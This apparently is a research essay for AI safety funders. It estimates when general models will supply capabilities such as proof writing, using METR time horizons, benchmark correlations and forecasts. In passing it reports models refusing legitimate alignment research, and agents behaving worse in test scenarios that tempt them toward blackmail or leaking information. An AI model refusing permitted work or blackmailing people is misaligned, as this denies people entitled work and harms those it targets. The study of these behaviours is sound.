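METR (2024) compared the gains from its own work on scaffolds with those from OpenAI's training. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including fixing servers, writing small programs and answering research questions. In a basic scaffold, the raw model completed 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, which had been further trained to follow instructions and use tools, completed 30%.

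METR then added tools to the scaffold for editing files and browsing the web, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two scaffolds published by other developers did worse than METR's basic scaffold.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argued that METR had got a low return on its labour compared with waiting six months for AI companies to train their models better.

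The experiment supports this only loosely. METR's 5% baseline came from a raw model that OpenAI did not sell to the public, so the first commercial version of GPT-4 may already have had part of the gain to 30%. METR did not test a six-month wait. It also expected substantial room for further improvement and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's limited service.

Another participant in the discussion objected that Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, exist because scaffolds make models much more useful. The commenter replied that Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of a standard set of software problems with little more than a command line, compared with 74% with a better scaffold. In this view, products like Cursor can help programmers a great deal without raising the model's benchmark scores much.

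METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, running GPT-5, with METR's simpler scaffolds. It measured the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Neither product gave a significant improvement. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. But METR's tasks run without human help, while programmers usually check on these agents as they work.

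Other evidence favours the objector. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs each model in several scaffolds. In the strongest cases, a scaffold designed for the task matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so this saving equals roughly two years of price declines. The effect varied a lot. On one benchmark, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others, and some specialised scaffolds may be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to work elsewhere.

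The setup around the model also made a large difference in theorem proving. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, the loop of Moalla and colleagues solved 69 of 100 PutnamBench problems, while the older loop solved 18 with the same model and limit. The newer loop did better mainly because it let the model make small edits, check them at once and look things up. On FATE-X, Opus 4.8 solved 63 problems in ordinary Claude Code, 73 with Lean tools added, and 83 in the researchers' own loop.

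So scaffolds still help, at least where a basic one wastes the model's effort, but that alone is not a reason for a safety funder to pay for them. Cursor and Claude Code are commercial products, so they are part of default supply. Anthropic can also train Claude inside Claude Code, and an outside team could hardly afford to do the same. A funder's best opportunity is probably a small project on a neglected task, such as connecting a general model to a proof checker. METR's reward model, which needed thousands of human ratings, shows the risk of more ambitious work.

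### From these cases to a base rate

For the systems with usable dates, the lead over general models was roughly as follows:

| Specialised system | First results | General models level or ahead | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 | May 2023 | November 2023 | 6 months at most |
| AlphaProof | July 2024 | December 2025 to October 2026 | 17 to 27 months |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | By February 2026 | 10 months at most |
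| LongCat-Flash-Prover | March 2026 | By October 2026 | 0 to 7 months |
| Best forecasting bots on Metaculus | Spring 2026 | Plain bots still behind | Not over |

AlphaProof is the clearest example of a project that produced results long before general models matched them. But it came from one of the world's richest AI developers, and outside users could not buy it in 2024, so they had a shorter head start than the table shows. LongCat-Flash-Prover may have had no lead over GPT-5.2, which was already on sale. For users who needed a downloadable model, its lead may have lasted until DeepSeek V4 Flash was released.

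Five cases are too few for a reliable average, and they are not a random sample. Specialised projects that never beat the models of their day rarely become well known, which makes the typical lead look too long. Publication can bias the record the other way, because researchers are more likely to publish a result when a general model overtakes a famous specialised system than when a chess engine beats a chatbot. Most of the cases come from mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and AI companies compete for high scores.

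Many of the comparisons also set an old specialised system against a new general model. MerLean, a specialised proving workflow, solved 10 of 23 graduate-level theorems with Opus 4.7, one more than the simple loop did with the same model. The loop then solved 13 with Opus 4.8. Moalla and colleagues think MerLean would probably improve with the newer model too, so it might have kept its advantage if somebody had updated it.

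If a proof-writing project like the university team's beats the general models available when it delivers, a reasonable starting assumption is that its lead will last six to ten months. If the team has only an even chance of beating them, the expected lead is three to five months.

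## Judging which capabilities general models will supply

The estimate of six to ten months covers only proof writing, and few proposals consist of a single task. General models will be able to do some parts of a project much sooner than others, so a funder should separate the parts before estimating a date for each.

### Five questions about each task

Besides fine-tuning and testing its model, the university team would have to decide which dangerous states of the grid are worth ruling out and write specifications for them. The funder can ask the same questions about each of these tasks:

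- Can somebody check the output cheaply?
- Is the task specified well enough that experts would agree on what counts as success?
- Does feedback come quickly?
- Is there plenty of training data for this type of work?
- Would AI companies make money from a model that does it well?

David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) uses all of these except the one about money, and also considers how many fields a task combines. It focuses mainly on what AI will be able to do, but a funder also needs to know whether any company has a reason to offer those capabilities.

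For proof search, the answers to most of the questions are favourable, mainly because Lean can check every attempt. Proofs about control software are scarce, but a developer can generate practice problems, as Google did for AlphaProof.

Writing the specifications looks very different, because Lean can't check whether they leave something out. It may take a review by several specialists, or an accident, to reveal a missing condition. There are few examples to learn from, and the market is small compared with that for ordinary programming.

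Some answers matter more than others, so it would be a mistake simply to count the favourable ones. Ease of checking matters most because it can make up for a lack of data. A lack of customers matters less because general models may learn the skill anyway.

Some tasks also look easier to check than they are. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if reasonable experts may disagree about the result. They point out that apparently crisp work contains many fuzzy decisions. For example, an agent that searches a model for dangerous behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. A funder should keep dividing the work until choices like these are separate tasks.

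### From execution to judgment

Africa sorts alignment research into four categories:

- **Specified execution** includes implementing a method from a paper, running a defined experiment or proving a lemma when the strategy is clear.
- **Open-ended technical work** stays within one field but has no set route, such as finding a new proof strategy or designing a test for sycophancy.
- **Formalisation** turns a vague concern into a precise question. One example is defining "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, so exactly that a test for it would measure the right thing.
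- **Strategic judgment** covers which research directions matter and how far to trust a model when the evidence conflicts.

In March 2026 he expected AI to automate nearly all execution of specified tasks within 6 to 12 months. He advised grantmakers to stop funding such work and instead fund open-ended technical work and formalisation. He also favoured tools that let experienced researchers direct many AI agents, and argued that choosing the right experiments becomes more valuable as experiments get cheaper.

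A project still needs a budget for execution to pay for computing power, access to models, and people to supervise the agents. The advice applies mainly to proposals whose largest cost is paying engineers to implement other people's ideas.

Africa thought that formalisation was holding back most of his team's research. Three of the team's five agendas explicitly lacked the right precise questions. A model could suggest 20 possible formalisations and might roughly double the pace of the work, but a person would have to recognise which one captured the concern. He expected no large change in the 18 months to September 2027. He admitted he had little quantitative evidence and asked readers to send suitable benchmarks.

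### What happened after March

Mathematics moved faster than Africa expected. The best model in March solved 37.5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and he tentatively estimated that well-scoped mathematical work would lag behind experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model later scored 98%. These problems have definite answers, so the result is much better evidence about technical work than about formalisation.

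AI agents have also become good at choosing research methods when they have a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on several safety benchmarks. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

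Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents because only they could learn from failed attempts. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck raised it somewhat.

Another experiment, which is harder to explain away, compared 30 runs that Chen and colleagues started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to performance. Picking a promising method is open-ended technical work, which Africa wanted to keep funding. But all ten faults already had public benchmarks, so people had already formalised the problems. Without a benchmark, the agents would have had no score to improve.

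The closest tests of formalisation measure related skills. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks of reasoning about questions that experiments can't easily settle. The most heavily weighted one measures how closely models' ratings of arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk match experts' ratings. The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index. The practical ceiling is about 91, because experts disagree on some ratings. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to saturate the argument benchmark in about a year. That would be just before Africa's 18 months run out.

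Being good at judging arguments apparently doesn't make a model good at judging research plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers rated higher. Claude Fable 5 did best, answering correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With little reasoning effort, it scored only 48%. Opus 5, which led the reasoning index, was near chance. The test has only 92 pairs, so each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

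A smaller experiment, described in *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, had mixed results. Seven models were given the main finding of a safety paper and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. Between them, the models recovered all eight hidden claims of one paper but only two of the seven in another. The newest models did not clearly beat older or smaller ones. The experiment covered just four papers, and a sensible proposal received no credit if the human researchers had not run it. One commenter also worried that the set-up had not brought out the models' full ability.

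Africa's claim about formalisation has therefore held up for its first nine months, though rising scores on conceptual reasoning give some reason to doubt that it held in the last few of those months. Anthropic staff helped build both the reasoning index and the proposal test, so at least one AI company now has measures of these skills that it could train against. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers was unsure how well such training would carry over to other hard-to-check research, since models would probably be much stronger already if that carry-over were easy to get.

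His advice on open-ended technical work has held up less well. By late 2026, a funder had good reason to expect that general models would learn to do much of the technical work that can already be scored automatically and reliably, without the funder's help and even if nobody has specified the method.

### Scoring whole research areas

A funder with many proposals may want a faster way to compare them. One safety researcher spent about a week rating ten research areas, five in safety and five in capabilities, to forecast the order in which AI would speed them up tenfold. Each area has a rating from 1 to 10 on seven factors, and a higher rating means that AI can speed up the work more easily. The ratings average the researcher's own judgment with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The researcher also chose the weights:

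score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ sum of weights

Of the safety areas, alignment theory scores lowest and dangerous-capability evaluations score highest. These evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help with a serious cyberattack.

| Factor | Weight | Alignment theory | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 2.12 | 7.62 |
| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 1.50 | 7.56 |
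| Available data | 0.2 | 3.00 | 4.12 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 1.38 | 3.62 |
| Short of labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 10.00 | 7.62 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 1.88 | 5.38 |
| **Score** | | **4.04** | **5.93** |

The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. Feedback explains much of the difference, since every safety area rates 4.38 or lower on it and every capabilities area rates 6.00 or higher. Building scaffolds for agents scores highest, at 7.35. Improving algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, scores only 5.37 because the experiments need so much computing power.

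The weights matter a great deal for individual areas. Alignment theory's weighted ratings add up to 34.76, and dividing by the total weight of 8.6 gives 4.04. But 25 of those points come from its perfect 10 for being short of labour. That rating is relevant to how much a field would gain from capable AI workers. It says nothing about whether general models can do the work, which is what the funder wants to know. Without this factor, the score becomes:

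(34.76 − 25) ÷ (8.6 − 2.5) = 9.76 ÷ 6.1 = 1.60

The same change lowers the safety average to 4.03 and raises the capabilities average to 7.27. Making the two averages equal would require moving the weight the other way, from 2.5 to about 5.4. So the order of the two groups is fairly robust to this weight, but the score for alignment theory is not.

Adding up the ratings also lets a high rating on one factor make up for a very low one on another. A shortage of researchers, for example, can offset a model's inability to tell a good theory from a bad one in the total, though it does nothing to fix that inability. For a single proposal, the separate ratings are more useful than the total.

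### Does the property improve as models improve?

Some proposals aim to change a property of models, such as honesty or resistance to attack. For these, a funder can look at whether more capable models already tend to have more of the property. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a statistical test for this, using 26 chat models that are now long outdated:

1. Put the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks in a table B, with one row per model, and rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
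2. Find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the set of benchmark weights along which the models differ most.
3. Calculate each model's general capability score, (B · PC₁)ᵢ for model i. This is a weighted sum of its rescaled results.
4. Rank the models by this score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The single capability score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. For the last step, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, its formula is

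ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, which gives an idea of what counts as high. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. About half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general capability.

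| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

A high correlation suggests that general progress will supply the property, and Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to consider moving to problems that will persist as models grow. A negative correlation means more capable models did worse. The result for biological weapons is unsurprising, since a model that knows more about biology will usually know more of the dangerous parts too.

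The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether general models will supply a capability such as calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Across language models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A funder who relied on the Brier score might therefore expect better models to become calibrated when they are only becoming more accurate.

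Even with a good measure, a high correlation is only modest evidence for waiting. The correlation compares models' ranks, so it could be just as high if the best models had only improved from 20% to 40% on a task where users need 99%. It may also be high because the companies with the most capable models have done the most safety training, in which case the measured property depends on those companies continuing that training. A low correlation doesn't prove that a problem needs a funder, because the benchmark may be poor or companies may be working on the problem directly.

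### What newer tests have found

Later work has made the test look more fragile. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Across the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed correlated at 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. When the scoring also gave credit for catching unsafe records, the correlation across the same 20 models was 0.71.

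Small samples can produce correlations by chance. Seven models seemed to show a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models the correlation was 0.02, and a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. R-Judge's headline score also had a more basic defect, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

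Scoring methods can also make unrelated benchmarks look alike. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks judged by a language model tended to agree with one another, even when they were meant to measure different things. In this analysis, having the same kind of judge predicted agreement better than having the same subject.

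Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for new models, correlates more strongly with reasoning ability than with other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. General progress will probably raise BBQ scores, but it might not reduce other kinds of bias.

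Safety is also several properties, not one that a funder could test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that one underlying ability explained 47% of the variation in 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks, while three together explained 77%. Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

Studies of how models choose to behave, as opposed to what they know, give little support for waiting. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents tend towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. It measured ability by users' ratings of models on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Wang and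 colleagues found that more knowledgeable models behaved somewhat worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation was −0.44 among 21 models but weakened to −0.16 among 40.

A funder using the test should run it on at least 20 current models, with two or more benchmarks that measure the same property in different ways. Comparing developers also helps, because Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. Company decisions are therefore a likely influence on safety, so the funder needs to ask what those companies have a reason to improve.

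### Which problems AI agents will actually work on

Some safety researchers hope to hand much of alignment research to AI agents. Their criteria for choosing suitable problems can also help a funder predict where AI labour will go.

Agents can speed up research on a problem more if many of them can work at once. Experiments on different models often need little coordination, while a theory may depend on one central question that nobody knows how to divide. The time each piece takes also matters. A team can build a hundred datasets in parallel, but if each takes a skilled person three weeks, agents that can only handle tasks that take such a person a day will not finish any of them on their own.

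Companies will probably direct most of this labour, at least at first, and they are more likely to use it on problems whose value their staff can recognise. An unusual mathematical theory might therefore get little attention even if the models were good enough to develop it. In that case, a funder could pay for the computing power instead of a specialised model.

Some fields are also prone to misleading progress. In interpretability, which studies the internal workings of models, a method might explain 40–60% of some behaviour and look impressive, although the details that matter for safety could lie in the last 1%. Agents could produce a great many such results without supplying what the funder needs, and this could happen even if every result were correct. (Whether people can trust AI-produced safety research is a separate problem.)

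The researchers also ask how directly a problem contributes to aligning far more capable AI. The answer doesn't affect whether general models will supply a capability by default, but a funder might reasonably ask this question first, since there is no point in sorting a project's tasks if its success would make little difference.

The following table sorts some example proposals as things stood in December 2026.

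| Proposal | Will general models supply it? | What people would still have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-writing model for power-grid software | Mostly | Correct specifications |
| Agents that repeat published safety experiments | Mostly | A choice of results worth repeating |
| Training methods that reduce sycophancy on existing benchmarks | Mostly | A reason for companies to use them |
| Forecasting bot for AI policy | Mostly, with a good scaffold | Questions that matter to officials |
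| Benchmark for a newly noticed kind of deception | Partly: test cases and grading code | A definition that captures the right behaviour |
| Theory of when one AI can safely train its successor | Partly: proofs of stated lemmas | The definitions and assumptions |

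## Forecasting when a capability will be available

General models will probably do most of the proof writing that the university team wants to automate. The foundation also needs to estimate when a model will first be able to do this work, and how long a utility will then have to wait before it can use that model. Public data on AI progress help a lot with the first estimate but much less with the second.

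### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs a model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

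P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon is an average, and success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models may therefore keep failing at a particular task for some time after the horizon exceeds its length.

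METR's professionals also start with little background, like a new freelancer, so they take longer than someone who already knows the code. If the university's own engineers estimate how long a proof would take them, the foundation should increase that estimate before comparing it with METR's times.

By May 2026 METR was warning that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, most of the human completion times for the new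 tasks are estimates, since few people have done the tasks.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. Changing the tasks can shift them even more. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different set of tasks and estimated a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with METR's estimate of about 12. It found a doubling time of 4.8 months.

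Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder for models by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for models increased much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, which is mildly reassuring for anyone extrapolating to longer tasks.

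### A task of 160 hours

Suppose that proving the main safety properties of one substation controller, with the specification already written, would take a skilled newcomer 160 hours, or four working weeks. The number of doublings still needed is

log₂(160 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6

At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach the task in about 9 months, in August 2027. At 7 months per doubling, METR's long-run average, they would reach it in about 18 months, in May 2028.

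The funder should first check that this is one task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If the proof consists of forty lemmas that engineers could prove separately in four hours each, current models may already be able to complete it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suspects that many long software projects can partly be split up like this. But she doubts that agents could divide all of them cleanly, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

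Requiring higher reliability pushes the date back a long way. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, a gap of about 2.5 doublings. METR has found similar trends at both levels, so the gap may stay roughly constant. Extending GPT-5's curve to 95% gives a gap of 5.2 doublings, but this is much more speculative. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. A 95% horizon has some of the same problems.

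| What the utility needs | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, automatic grading | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 80% success, automatic grading | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 95% success, automatic grading | 7.8 | 28 months | 54 months |
| 50% success on messy work | 6.3 | 23 months | 44 months |

A proof checker makes low reliability more tolerable, because the utility can run the model again whenever Lean rejects a proof. But attempts at the same task are not independent, so five attempts with a 50% chance each will produce a valid proof less often than the 97% that independence would imply. GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts would have helped little on those.

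### When nobody can grade the work automatically

The last row of the table uses data from real work at OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, so a 160-hour task is log₂(160 ÷ 2) ≈ 6.3 doublings away.

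The same data suggest that agents are improving quickly on this work too. In March they completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long. Taken at face value, these results imply that the length of task agents can handle doubles in less than seven months. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

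Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from company data. He finds that extrapolating from METR's chart overestimates 80% horizons on real work by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Faisal reports Naam's underlying figures as 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

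An 80% horizon on real work is a harsh measure, though. If more than a fifth of the tasks people assign are impossible as described, no model can reach 80%. The share of tasks that agents complete also falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the 80% horizon is very short and can be far below the 50% horizon. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to promise a utility dependable, unsupervised work by 2028, but it is weaker evidence about when an engineer could usefully delegate half of a job.

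There is no comparable trend for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Three or four ratings like these show the direction of progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that the recent acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to check. The foundation should therefore give more weight to slow rates of progress when it forecasts how well models will write specifications.

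### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Some tasks have no sensible human time. For these, a funder can use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale by fitting a curve to them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Because all the benchmarks share one scale for C, Epoch can compare models evaluated on different benchmarks.

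Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record. According to Epoch's September 2026 analysis, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

A funder can place its own test on this scale. Suppose a model with an index of 160 passes 20% of the utility's proof tasks and one with 174 passes 45%. On the log-odds scale, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), these pass rates are −1.39 and −0.20, a gain of 0.085 per index point. Reaching 80%, or 1.39, would take about 19 more points, or 16 months at the usual pace. Two models are too few to estimate the curve reliably, so the funder should test five or six of different ages.

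The index alone won't show whether a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. All six, including the two at the top of the index, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch runs separate benchmarks, such as MirrorCode for programming, and a funder whose task closely resembles one of them should give that benchmark's results more weight than the index.

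### From a capable model to a usable tool

METR's 27-hour figure applies to public models, so a forecast based on it already includes the wait for a release. Company announcements often leave out that wait. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" by the date it had set a year before, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents still failed most four-to-eight-hour tasks when they worked without help. A utility that had planned around the announced date would have been disappointed, even with full access to OpenAI's internal tools.

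High prices can make some customers wait longer for a capability. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at public prices, and one researcher in ten used at least $23,000 worth. To match the median, a utility would pay an extra $600,000 per engineer over 250 working days. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. If so, a utility that can afford $240 a day would wait roughly a year longer than a customer who can pay the full price.

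Confidentiality may rule out the best models. METR has this problem with its own private tasks, and it has to find a host that retains no data when it tests a downloadable model. The foundation can estimate how far downloadable models lag behind frontier models by running its test on the best downloadable model and on older frontier models. If the downloadable model does about as well as a frontier model released nine months earlier, nine months is a reasonable first guess.

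Models may also refuse legitimate safety work. In March 2026 Africa reported that staff at AISI had found Claude too ready to refuse alignment research. An engineer who asks a model to look for ways to black out a grid, in order to prove they can't work, could easily run into the same problem. The foundation should include such requests in its test.

Integration probably takes longest. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Nearly everyone inside OpenAI used it, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. A utility that needs a year to approve new software will be slower to adopt such tools than most of those outside users.

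Some of these delays overlap. Prices fall while the utility is still negotiating access, for example, but the utility can't approve a model before it exists. For the controller proof, a total delay of 6 to 18 months after a suitable public model appears seems plausible.

People may also get much of the benefit before a model can do the whole task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. If the utility only wants its specialists to write proofs twice as fast, the default date could be a year or more earlier than the one in the table.

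### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most people who forecast AI progress in 2024 and 2025 underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with what happened. The groups included LEAP, a panel made up of experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
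| 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most LEAP forecasters) | April 2026 |
| 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 (most LEAP forecasters) | 5.7% |

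Todd attributes some of his errors to misreading benchmark scores. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can come just before a steep rise. He also thought the faster progress since 2024 might revert to the older trend.

Forecasts of wider effects were more accurate. Most forecasters expected little change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, what they promised within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. Some technical forecasts also expected progress too soon. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

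Africa's extrapolations are harder to score. In March 2026 he started from a horizon of 14.5 hours, which he suspected was too high, and considered three doubling times. Carrying each of them forward to METR's report of 20 November gives the following figures:

| Africa's case | Doubling time | Implied horizon in November |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 210 days | 33 hours |
| Moderate | 129 days | 56 hours |
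| Aggressive | 90 days | 100 hours |

Africa's moderate case was too cautious about the pace, since METR's new doubling time of about 110 days is shorter than he forecast. Nobody can fairly score his forecast of the level, because METR changed its tasks. Its 27 hours in November is below even his conservative case, but the new tasks give lower results than the old ones. At 110 days per doubling, 27 hours in November implies only about 5.5 hours for the best model in March, less than half of what METR had measured on its old tasks.

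Cotra's forecasts have the same difficulty. In January she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. On the new tasks, her January forecast looks very accurate and her revision much too high. A funder should record the exact tasks along with any forecast, so that a later change of benchmark doesn't affect whether the forecast counts as correct.

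Even forecasters who publish full probability distributions can be badly surprised. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's fastest forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that it was. They relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

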